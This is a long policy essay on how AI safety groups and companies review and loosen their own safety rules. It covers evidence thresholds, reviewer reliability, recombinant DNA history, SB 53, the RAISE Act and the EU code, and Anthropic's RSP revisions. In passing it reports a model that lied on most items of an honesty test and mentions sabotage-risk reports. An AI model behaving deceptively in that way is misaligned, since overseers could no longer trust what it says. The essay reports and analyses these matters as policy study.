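In this hypothetical example, a small safety group has discovered a cheaper way to train large models, and four people know about it.

| Part | Text of the rule |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The four people on the access list do not describe the method, or hint that it exists, to anyone else. This includes AI systems that other companies run. |
| Premises | No public paper or code contains the method. We know of no AI company that uses it. It would cut the cost of training a frontier model by at least a third. People working on defences can make progress without it. |
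| Premise check | Every ten weeks Paul Reyes reads the new papers in the field and reports to Helen Brandt. He cannot change the rule. |
| Review date | 1 October 2027 |
| Triggers for an early review | Someone with no connection to the group publishes two of the method's three steps together, or describes the method to one of us. Brandt decides within seven days. |
| Trigger for immediate action | One of us suspects a leak. Nobody comments on it, and Brandt decides within two days whom to warn. |
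| Decision-maker | Helen Brandt |
| Default | If Brandt has recorded no decision by the review date, the method stays private but her authority over it ends. Within 14 days the file goes to Ines Roth, an outside adviser, who decides. The same happens if the group closes. |

The group adopts the rule on 4 January 2027, so the full review comes after about nine months, close to the interval the earlier formula gives when a review might wrongly loosen a rule. The rule keeps the method private by default because the group can't undo publication. But a review date alone would let Brandt keep the method private forever by never holding the review. The group therefore applies the sunset clause to her authority, which she loses if she doesn't use it. If Roth also does nothing, the method stays private, and the group accepts that risk.

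On 9 June a university team posts a paper that contains two of the three steps. Reyes spots it, and Brandt has until 16 June to decide what to do. Brandt concludes that the missing step accounts for most of the savings, so she keeps it private. The others may discuss the published steps if someone else brings them up, but they may not recommend the paper, since that could draw attention to it. Brandt writes down the date and her reasons for revising the rule, and anyone on the list can see what changed.

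In September one of the four receives a job offer from an AI company. He proposes publishing everything because, he says, others are bound to find the last step soon. He may be right, but no trigger has occurred, so his argument can wait three weeks for the review, when Brandt will compare it with the premises the four agreed to in January. He can't speed things up by giving the method to a friend and pointing to the friend's paper, because the rule only counts people with no connection to the group.

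Brandt is on leave on 1 October and hasn't made a decision, so Roth has the file by 15 October. If the man with the job offer hoped the rule would lapse, Brandt's absence hasn't helped him, and she can't postpone the question any longer.

The premise about AI companies is the weakest, because Reyes reads only published papers and no trigger the group can observe will reliably show that a company uses the method. At the review, Roth has to estimate how likely the companies are to have the method already, even though nothing visible has happened. She might start with how long the university team took to find the first two steps.

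## Who approves a change, what evidence it needs and who is told

Ines Roth will never be certain whether AI companies already use the secret training method, so she has to decide how sure she needs to be before publishing it. That depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### How much evidence a change needs

Let p be the probability that the premise of a rule has failed. (If the rule has several premises, p is the probability that too few remain to justify it.) If Roth loosens the rule while the premise still holds, her mistake costs L. If she keeps the rule after the premise has failed, her mistake costs K. Loosening therefore has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, and keeping the rule has an expected cost of pK. Loosening is better when

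$$(1-p)L < pK, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{L+K}.$$

When L = 9 and K = 1, she should loosen the rule only if p is above 0.9. At p = 0.8, the premise has probably failed, but loosening the rule would still have an expected loss of 1.8, compared with 0.8 for keeping it.

A group can use the same cutoff to decide when to tighten a rule. Suppose a company has relaxed its limits on which staff can use an untested model, and L is again 9 and K is 1. It should restore the limits as soon as it sees more than a 10 percent chance that the original reason for them still holds. With these values, people need strong evidence to loosen a rule but only weak evidence to tighten it. This asymmetry exists only because L is larger than K, which isn't true of every rule. The values of L and K in this table are invented.

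| Decision | L | K | Probability needed to loosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a method that makes training much cheaper | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Publish the same method, if the next review is three times as far away | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Discuss already published arguments with one official | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Advise legislators who are about to pass an AI law | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |

The second row differs from the first because the harm from keeping an outdated rule builds up until somebody reviews it. A group that reviews a rule often can demand more evidence each time, since a wrong refusal to change it won't last long. L stays at 9 because nobody can take back a publication, however soon the next review comes.

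In the last row, loosening the rule should take less evidence than keeping it. If someone has avoided governments for years and officials are about to pass a bad law that she could improve, a 20 percent chance that her reason for silence no longer applies is enough for her to change her mind. She may still feel that caution requires near certainty.

It isn't always clear whether a change tightens the rules or loosens them. A company that stops publishing its safety test results tightens its secrecy but loosens its reporting. If its policy is to accept weak evidence for any tightening, it could make this change easily, even though outsiders might lose their best way of noticing a danger. Tightening can also be hard to undo. If a group closes a research programme because it might help capabilities, the staff will find other jobs, and the group may be unable to restart the work if it later finds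 that the worry was mistaken.

A careful reviewer can distort the calculation by reporting p as 0.85 to be safe when she believes it is 0.95. The cutoff of 0.9 already accounts for the greater harm of loosening a rule wrongly, so she would count that harm twice and keep a rule she should change. People who want a change can make the opposite error by arguing that L was never as large as everyone thought. A group can limit this by writing down L and K when it adopts the rule and requiring a separate justification for any later change to them.

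### What a reviewer's advice is worth

Someone who wants to loosen a rule will usually find evidence to support the change, so groups ask a person with no stake in the decision to check that evidence. This check helps less if the reviewer would often give the same advice even when the premise behind the rule still held.

Suppose a group thinks it equally likely that a premise has failed or still holds. A lenient reviewer recommends loosening in 90 percent of cases where the premise has failed, and also in 60 percent of cases where it holds. If he recommends loosening, the probability that the premise has failed becomes

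$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.6.$$

A strict reviewer also recommends loosening in 90 percent of cases where the premise has failed, but in only 5 percent of cases where it holds. Her recommendation raises the probability to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.95.$$

With L = 9 and K = 1, the strict reviewer's recommendation is enough to justify the change, but the lenient reviewer's falls far short. Six lenient reviewers would all have to recommend loosening to raise the probability above 0.9, assuming they make their mistakes independently. They probably don't if they have all read the same memo from the person proposing the change.

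The lenient reviewer is more useful when he advises against a change. He does this in 40 percent of cases where the premise holds and only 10 percent of cases where it has failed, so his objection lowers the probability that the premise has failed from 0.5 to 0.2. Because he approves most changes, the group should probably stop when he has doubts.

The group's starting estimate also matters. If the group put the chance that the premise had failed at only 20 percent, the strict reviewer's recommendation would raise it to 82 percent, still short of 90. A second strict reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion would raise it to almost 99 percent.

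A group can roughly estimate a reviewer's error rates by giving her old or invented cases where it knows that the rule's premise held. Given three such cases, a lenient reviewer would correctly advise keeping all three rules only 6 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for a strict one. Even three cases can therefore expose a reviewer who approves changes too readily, provided she can't tell which cases are tests.

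The group should also name its reviewer before anyone proposes a change, so that nobody can consult several reviewers and report only the most favourable answer. If a strict reviewer has a 5 percent chance of wrongly recommending a looser rule, the chance that at least one of five independent reviewers does so is 23 percent.

Independence makes low error rates more likely but doesn't guarantee them. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines an independent external party as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and whose conclusions the company doesn't control. Someone could meet this definition but know so little about AI that her recommendation would be no more accurate than a coin toss, which would leave the probability at 0.5.

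Few reviewers are both independent and knowledgeable. Anthropic argues that broader outside review of its risk reports isn't feasible yet because no well-established organizations exist to do it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, reply that the company could help create such organizations by committing to use them, since a new organization needs to know it will have clients.

### How the United States relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA

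Biologists faced a decision like this in the 1970s about recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments, partly because they feared that bacteria carrying foreign genes might escape and spread disease. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to its estimated risk. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines, binding on the laboratories it funded, that prohibited some experiments and assigned the others to four levels of physical containment.

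Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, was responsible for revising the guidelines, with advice from a committee that was at first mostly scientists. In 1978 Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary above him, enlarged the committee and added members to represent the public. Under the revised guidelines, the director had to publish proposed major changes for comment, take the committee's advice, and determine that a change presented no significant risk to health or the environment. People who wanted looser rules therefore had to make a case for them. This is sensible if L is much larger than K.

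Much of the evidence for loosening the rules on recombinant DNA research concerned *E. coli* K-12, a weakened laboratory strain of a common gut bacterium. In feeding studies, it had not survived long in the human intestine. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease and gut bacteria met at Falmouth, Massachusetts. According to the chairman, they agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not make K-12 cause epidemics. Many of them did not do recombinant DNA research, so they had less to gain from looser rules than the molecular biologists did.

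The NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978, again in 1980 and further over the next few years. It also tested the premise. Researchers put DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, into K-12 under the strictest containment and exposed mice to the bacteria. They published their results in March 1979, about two months after the first relaxed guidelines took effect. Mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected, which reassured most biologists. But some forms of the recombinant DNA did infect mice when the researchers purified and injected it, and critics complained that supporters of the relaxation ignored this result.

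Some participants in the Falmouth meeting told the NIH that the meeting had reached no agreement on whether foreign DNA could pass from K-12 to hardier strains that live in people. The historian Susan Wright later argued that officials had focused on whether K-12 could start an epidemic and neglected other hazards, and that competition from industry and foreign laboratories had pushed them to relax the rules quickly. Others objected that the NIH was regulating research that it also funded and promoted.

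The relaxation has turned out well, in that recombinant DNA research has caused no known epidemic in almost fifty years. This doesn't prove that Fredrickson had enough evidence in 1978, since he could have decided too early and been lucky. But the NIH reduced the harm a mistake could do in two ways. It loosened the rules in stages, so trouble with milder experiments might have shown up before it relaxed the rules for riskier ones, and it put people from outside science on its advisory committee. Critics got less of what they wanted on the choice of questions, which matters because even a reviewer with excellent judgement about K-12 gives no information about a hazard that nobody asked her to assess.

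An AI safety group can copy the stages more easily for some rules than for others. Under a new rule about contact with officials, it could talk to one official before it talks to ten. But it can't test a new rule about publication by releasing a small part of a training method, because that part may be all a competent company needs.

### What the law requires of AI developers

Governments have begun to regulate how large developers change their frontier safety frameworks, the published policies on how a company will test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The main texts are the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025); New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026); and the safety chapter of the European Commission's code.

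| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status at the end of 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In use, but voluntary |
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least once a year | Every 12 months after a model goes on the market |
| Earlier review | On criteria that the developer chooses | On criteria that the developer chooses | When the developer has reasonable grounds to think the framework, or its compliance with it, is materially undermined |
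| Who must hear of a change | The public, within 30 days | The public, within 30 days | The EU's AI Office, within five business days |
| Required explanation | A justification for any material change | A justification for any material change | How and why, for every update |
| Outside approval | None | None | None |

Both state laws apply these duties only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Companies can comply with the EU's AI Act without signing the code. The Commission could enforce the act's rules on these models from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

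The state laws give a developer 30 days after it changes its framework to publish the change, so they don't give the public advance notice. Suppose a company loosens its framework on Monday, 1 March 2027 and releases a model under the new version the next day. California and New York would give it until 31 March to publish the change. By then people would have been using the model for four weeks, though the report that must accompany the release might contain some clues about the change. If the company had signed the EU code, it would also have to show the AI Office the unredacted framework by 8 March.

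The state laws leave a lot to the developer's judgement. DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 doesn't define a "material modification", so a company can decide that a small change in wording needs no announcement. Neither state law specifies what evidence a justification must contain, so a developer could write that a premise has failed, that a competitor has moved ahead or that the old rule was inconvenient. A company that invents a reason takes a legal risk, because the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements, but it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

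Under the code, a company has to record how and why it made each update, give the update a version number and date, and describe its process for approving new versions. In a yearly assessment, it must list any times it failed to follow the framework and explain why. It must also consider whether the framework will suit the models it expects to build over the next 12 months, a forward-looking check similar to the premise check described earlier. Most of this goes to the AI Office. The company has to publish only a summary, and only as far as that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information.

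Californians may learn late that a company has loosened a rule, but they can read all of the company's explanation except any redactions, while Europeans depend on the AI Office to notice and object. Combining the two approaches would be better. The AI Office could examine confidential evidence in the first week, and the public could then see every changed sentence.

Penalties for violations are small relative to the revenue of companies this size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Both states can penalize a company for breaking its own framework, so a company that expects to break a rule has some incentive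 to loosen it first and publish a justification afterwards.

A company may also be able to choose which of its promises the law covers. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic published a separate and much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its detailed safety policy as a voluntary document. Anthropic might then have no legal duty to justify changes to the voluntary policy. But SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and the detailed policy arguably fits that definition too.

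Employees may be the first to know when a company has changed its practice without changing the document. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe their employer has violated the law and tell the attorney general. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. Such reports could reveal changes that outsiders can't see, but only if an employee is willing to make them.

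The California Legislature also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department can't change the definitions itself, so the 10²⁶ threshold will stay until legislators act. New York gave more power to the office that administers its RAISE Act, which can write new rules and could require developers to send it their frameworks directly.

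Both state laws may face a federal challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they think impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". A company that reviews its framework only because California requires it might stop if a court struck the law down. Writing the yearly review into the framework itself would be safer.

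### Who should approve a change inside a company

Since the law requires no outside approval, the company chooses who approves a change. The European Commission's code describes one arrangement that is presumed adequate. In this arrangement, the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks from their models. A different executive, who runs neither, supports and monitors their work. A board committee oversees all of these executives, and an internal auditor or similar person reports to the committee on whether the system is working.

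This separates the people who gain from a looser rule from at least some of those who judge it. But all the executives may own shares in the company, and the board will probably hear about the danger from the same few researchers. The board could therefore be a lenient reviewer, in which case its approval would only slightly raise the probability that a change is right. Anthropic's current policy requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust for some risk reports but, as Williams and Freund explain, reports go to an outside reviewer only under narrow conditions.

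Gallagher would rather companies didn't write the standards themselves. She compares AI with accounting, where a federal regulator supervises an expert nonprofit that writes the standards, and a company can't rewrite the rules its auditor will apply. Dean Ball, whom she cites as an opponent, thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to settle on the best standards. Both could be right about different rules. An outside body might take a year to update a test for biological weapons risk, and the test could be obsolete by then. It would have much less trouble maintaining a rule that a company can't loosen its framework without an independent review.

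### What outside trackers have found

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, records changes to AI companies' safety policies, and apparent violations of them, on a site called Watchtower. In the cases Gallagher describes, its staff compared a policy's text with the company's model reports and test scores. In Google's case, they also asked the company to explain the difference.

In February 2026 Google released a new version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that the existing ones applied because the mode ran on the older model, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after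 the release, Google announced Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that people had been using an unannounced model during that week. The timing makes this plausible, but Google didn't confirm it.

xAI narrowed one of its rules by interpretation, without changing the text. In August 2025 the company published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. The company said the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A program that checks the policy page for edits would have missed this change.

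OpenAI also relied on interpretation after it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It said that the wording of a safeguard was ambiguous and that the safeguard applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found no ambiguity in the text. No independent body could settle the question before the release.

Changes to a policy's text can also go unnoticed even when the company announces the new version. OpenAI published an updated framework in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported Adler's complaint that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose). Adler called this "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that OpenAI had updated the document. Anthropic had also left the removal of its ASL-4 promise out of its main list of changes.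 In both cases, outsiders had to compare the old and new versions to find what was missing.

These cases show that quiet changes happen, but not how often. Gallagher gives no total for the policies the group has checked or the edits it has found, and she chose cases to support an argument against self-regulation. A better estimate would need a fixed list of companies, a daily copy of each policy, and two people who classify each edit without knowing which company made it. They could then report how many edits weakened a rule and how many of those the companies had announced.

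METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), first published in August 2024 and updated since, compares the published policies of twelve companies. It is useful for finding commitments that one company makes and another doesn't, but a comparison every year or so will miss the date of an edit. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues repeatedly asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek about more than 400 social issues and recorded which requests the models refused, rather than relying on policy documents. Changes in the refusals over time revealed policy changes that the companies had not announced.

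The same method could detect some changes to safety rules, such as a company's decision to let a model answer more questions about viruses. The results would need to be interpreted carefully, because retraining a model can accidentally change what it refuses. The method can't detect changes to rules about internal use, such as who may run an unreleased model, because outsiders have nothing to test.

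Trackers that report only violations can also discourage companies from making specific promises. A company that promises to keep a model below 50 percent on a named test can be caught breaking that promise, so it can look worse than a company whose policy is too vague to violate. Trackers could reduce this problem by also recording which companies have made no specific promise.

### What a small group can use instead of a board

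An independent researcher or a group of four has no board, and the state laws don't apply to them. They can still get most of what a board is supposed to provide by naming a reviewer in advance, asking her the right question and keeping a record that someone else can check.

The reviewer should be someone who gains nothing from the change and knows enough to recognize a bad argument. For a rule against capabilities work, this might be a former colleague who has left the field. She should write down her own estimate of p before hearing what the others think, so that their confidence doesn't influence it. One good reviewer is usually enough if the group can reverse the change, but an irreversible change is worth the extra trouble of finding two who don't consult each other.

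When a change involves a secret, the reviewer has to be someone the group already trusts with it, because each new person who knows it adds to the risk of a leak. Conjecture's requirement to consult trusted outsiders carried the same risk. A reviewer can sometimes assess the change without being told the dangerous part, using facts such as how much of the method others have published and how much of the saving depends on the rest. The reviewer then has to trust the group's account, so this works better when the people supplying the facts disagree about the change.

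A record keeps the reasons from shifting later. METR (2025) has published a sample framework for AI companies with sections on what triggers an assessment, what the assessment covers and how to log changes. A small group could fit all three on a page. The group with the secret training method might record Roth's review like this:

| Part | Entry for 13 October 2027 |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Publish the whole method |
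| Who proposed it | A member with a job offer from an AI company |
| Premise in doubt | No AI company uses the method |
| Evidence | A university team published two of the three steps in June. Nobody has published the third. |
| Probability that the premise has failed | 0.7 |
| Probability needed | 0.9 |
| Decision | Ines Roth keeps the method private. |
| What would change it | An unconnected team publishes the third step. |
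| Who is told | The four members. The group's main funder learns only that the review took place. |

Roth gave the job candidate's advice very little weight because she guessed that he would recommend publication 90 percent of the time if companies already had the method and 85 percent of the time if they didn't. If she had started from even odds, his recommendation would have raised the probability that companies had the method only to 0.51. She moved to 0.7 mainly because of the university paper. He may resent this, but he can read the entry and see that a paper from an unconnected team would count for much more than his opinion.

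The record includes a proposal that Roth rejected, so the next reviewer can see that the argument has already failed and ask what has happened since. Without that entry, the proposer could make the same argument every few months until he reached a reviewer who was tired or new.

People who relied on the old rule need to hear about a revision. A donor may have funded the group because it avoided capabilities work, and a researcher may have shared an idea because the group had promised to keep it private. If possible, they should hear before the change takes effect, while they can still object or withdraw. If the rule covers secret material, the group can tell them that it has changed who has access, without describing the material.

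Someone who works alone can let a reviewer check later that she hasn't changed her record, without making the record public. She can do this with a hash function, a program that turns any text into a short string of characters and produces a different string if the text is edited even slightly. She writes her rule, its premises and her values of L and K in a file, adds a long random number so that nobody can guess the contents, and posts the string publicly. If she later revises the rule, she can show the original file to her reviewer, who runs the same program and confirms that it produces the string she posted. A match shows that she didn't rewrite her reasons to fit her decision, unless she posted several versions and showed only the convenient one. She should therefore send the string directly to the reviewer on the day she adopts the rule.

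## How Anthropic and OpenAI revised their safety policies

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and it keeps the old ones online, so outsiders can compare them. The policy describes how the company will test its models for catastrophic risks and what it will do about any it finds. In the first version, Anthropic promised to pause if its models were about to reach the next level of danger and it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. People disagree about whether the company corrected a design mistake or broke its word.

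### The policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy from if-then commitments and called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2, and Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. It expected some of those later safeguards to be too hard for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped governments would see the danger by then and help.

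In its public log of versions, Anthropic (2026) gives these changes and reasons up to May 2026:

| Version | Main change | Reason in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of every three | To avoid rushed, lower-quality tests |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and two thresholds for AI research instead of one | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
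| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause, but new public goals and risk reports | A separate post explains the rewrite |
| 3.1, April 2026 | A clearer definition of doubled AI progress, and a statement that Anthropic may still pause | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None |
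| 3.3, May 2026 | A revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To track the threat better |

The log doesn't name anyone who approved these versions, but it does describe the company's lapses. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found four of them. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had changed some placeholder tests without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, and in one area the company hadn't designed its tests to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had put anyone at much risk, which is plausible for the three-day delay. It responded to that delay by doubling the interval between tests, though a two-week grace period would have solved the problem.

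Version 2.2 is harder to judge. Anthropic published it on 14 May 2025, the same month it first activated the ASL-3 safeguards. Under the earlier text, the security standard excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, later wrote that staff had understood the standard in different ways. Some thought it had to stop even skilled employees with authorized access from stealing a model, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. So the new wording may match what other staff had always intended. But Anthropic settled the ambiguity in its own favour just as the rule began to apply, and outsiders could not tell whether it had clarified the rule or weakened it.

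### What changed in version 3.0

Williams and Freund, who compared the versions for the research organization GovAI, describe a much larger change in February 2026:

| Matter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can't make a dangerous model safe enough | It pauses | It makes no promise to pause |
| Protection against theft by the most capable states | Anthropic's own future requirement | A recommendation to the whole industry |
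| A model can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher | Anthropic must show that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | The threshold no longer exists |
| Competitors have weaker safeguards | Anthropic starts high and may come down | Anthropic starts lower and goes up if others do, or if it has a clear lead |
| Overall risk from its models | No regular report | A report every three to six months, which also covers some internal models |

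Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard it already had. It still commits to ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold in the row about AI researchers, but said that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage even though the threshold had not been crossed. Two weeks later it removed the threshold, before the requirement tied to it had taken effect.

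Anthropic's main reason for giving up the pledge was a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", though the company thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Its decision therefore rested partly on a forecast about its rivals. It had firmer evidence about governments, which had done less than it had hoped back in 2023.

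Karnofsky led the rewrite, which he had been pushing for since February 2025. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, said that staff could follow early discussions from January 2025 and had seen near-final drafts for at least three months. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the board approved the changes only "very recently". Some outsiders commented on private previews. Most people who had taken the pause pledge seriously learned that it was gone when Anthropic announced the new version.

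### Whether the escape clause could have worked

Anthropic's policy already had an escape clause, a provision that releases someone from a rule under conditions stated in advance, so the company could avoid pausing without rewriting the policy. When METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, with Karnofsky's help, it suggested an escape clause for a company whose rivals were creating unacceptable risks. The company could continue only after it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and governments that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe.

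Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version, from October 2024, was broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

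The economist Susanne Lohmann studied this kind of arrangement in a 1992 paper on monetary policy. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who is stricter about inflation than it is, but it can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. A large enough penalty keeps the government from overruling the banker just to boost the economy briefly. As long as the penalty isn't too large, the government can still overrule the banker in a severe crisis, and a banker who knows this will give way before being overruled.

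The penalty for using an AI company's clause also needs to fall in the middle range. Suppose that going ahead is worth 5 more to a company than pausing under ordinary commercial pressure, and 50 more in a real emergency. If the penalty is 20, the company will use the clause only in the emergency. If it is 2, the company will also use the clause under ordinary commercial pressure.

But the company has other ways to avoid a pause. Let C be the cost of using the clause, R the cost of rewriting the policy, and D the cost of reporting that a model is below the threshold when it probably isn't. If going ahead is worth G more than pausing, the company will go ahead when

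$$G > \min(C, R, D).$$

| Way to avoid a pause | Invented cost | Cost if outsiders judge the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Use the escape clause (C) | 20 | 20 |
| Rewrite the policy (R) | 8 | 8 |
| Report that the model is below the threshold (D) | 3 | 30 |

The escape clause is the same in the middle and last columns. In the middle column, the company avoids pausing under ordinary pressure because a favourable report costs only 3. In the last column, avoiding a pause costs at least 8, so the company pauses under ordinary pressure but can still go ahead in an emergency.

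Anthropic never used its clause, so nobody knows what the consequences would have been. A company that publicly called its own products part of a catastrophic risk would probably alarm its customers. Karnofsky, however, expected very little reaction, and feared that other developers would conclude they could drop their commitments as soon as these became inconvenient. Anthropic did rewrite its policy, even though this took about a year and damaged trust in the company. A favourable report may have been the easiest option, and Karnofsky described enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, but he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments.

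The broader clause would therefore probably not have deterred misuse by itself. Anthropic would have decided whether a rival's safeguards were equivalent to its own and how much risk its model added. As Williams and Freund point out, using the clause would have given the company a reason to argue that this added risk was small even when it wasn't.

### Karnofsky's case for the new version

Karnofsky thinks the old policy was harming safety work, partly because its later targets were out of reach, so he doesn't regard version 3.0 as a sad necessity. People generally understood the old policy to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its models from state hackers once they crossed the next thresholds, and its leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing them within two years. He saw no way to be ready in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the business so much that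 it amounted to a pause. The research organization RAND had said that its highest standard of security for AI models was "currently not possible". With no realistic plan, staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

ASL-3 had worked much better. To make it hard for people to trick a model into helping with weapons, Anthropic needed researchers to build filters, engineers to run them on every product, and other staff to deal with customers whose legitimate requests the filters blocked. Karnofsky believes the company would not have managed this without something like the policy, because everyone knew its leaders had publicly set the goal. He isn't sure the result was worth the effort. He concluded that a public goal motivates people best when it is ambitious but seems achievable to them.

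He also argues that the old policy discouraged honesty about risk. If assessors found that a model had crossed a high threshold, the company would have to stop or slow down, at great cost and, in his view, for little public benefit. Assessors should find it easier to admit bad news in a risk report that carries no automatic penalty. This is plausible, but it also implies that Anthropic's judgements can be swayed when an honest answer would hurt its business. A report of high risk would still hurt sales and invite regulation, so the new system reduces the pressure to understate risk but doesn't remove it.

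Karnofsky also expected that a company that paused while the evidence of risk was unclear would look deluded and encourage its rivals. In 2023 he had imagined a line that a company would cross early enough to avoid causing serious risk, but late enough that its evidence would persuade governments to act. Anthropic's experience assessing the risk from biological weapons suggested that no such line exists. It activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic adds that more powerful models become available before such studies finish.

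Uncertainty about the danger is normally a reason for caution, so this argument depends on what a pause by one company would do. The pause would achieve little if rivals quickly took the company's place, even if the danger was real, but it might be worthwhile despite the weak evidence if it persuaded governments or other companies to slow down. Karnofsky thinks a pause could be right in some future circumstances and has a private document describing them. He won't turn it into a commitment because he doubts he could define those circumstances well enough in advance.

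### Objections and replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, says that when he asked Anthropic employees about the company's alleged promise not to advance the frontier, they offered the policy as a firmer commitment, telling him more than a dozen times that it tied the company to the mast. He thinks it was wrong to call the old policy a commitment, because Anthropic's leaders could change it if they no longer thought pausing was a good idea. In his view, that was the most important condition, and the policy never stated it.

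An old exchange has become central to this dispute. A critic had complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic couldn't have read the document. After version 3.0, he explained that he had meant only that the policy specified the conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them. His original words can be read that way. But someone who asks when a company will pause usually wants to know what it will do, and Hubinger gave no hint that the conditions might change.

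Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He wants its employees to say they "intend" to do things instead of saying they are "committed" to them. He also worries that Anthropic has made it easier for every company to justify going ahead by pointing to a less careful rival. Chris Painter of METR raised the concern that, without a threshold that temporarily stops development, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

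Neither Habryka nor Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have kept the pledge just because it had made it. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable. He would like the company to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a general pause, but he thinks stopping because of the policy would have looked like self-sabotage. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting the change before it had to choose. Much of their disagreement with Karnofsky is therefore about what consequences the company should face for changing its mind.

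Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave people too strong an impression that it had bound itself. But he says he always expected the first version to change fundamentally, and that he would have argued for a far less ambitious one if he had known people would treat it as permanent. He answers the complaint that Anthropic can revise its commitments whenever it likes by saying that this revision took a long and difficult year. He wants some friction to remain, but he doesn't want people to start with a strong presumption against any change that loosens a rule.

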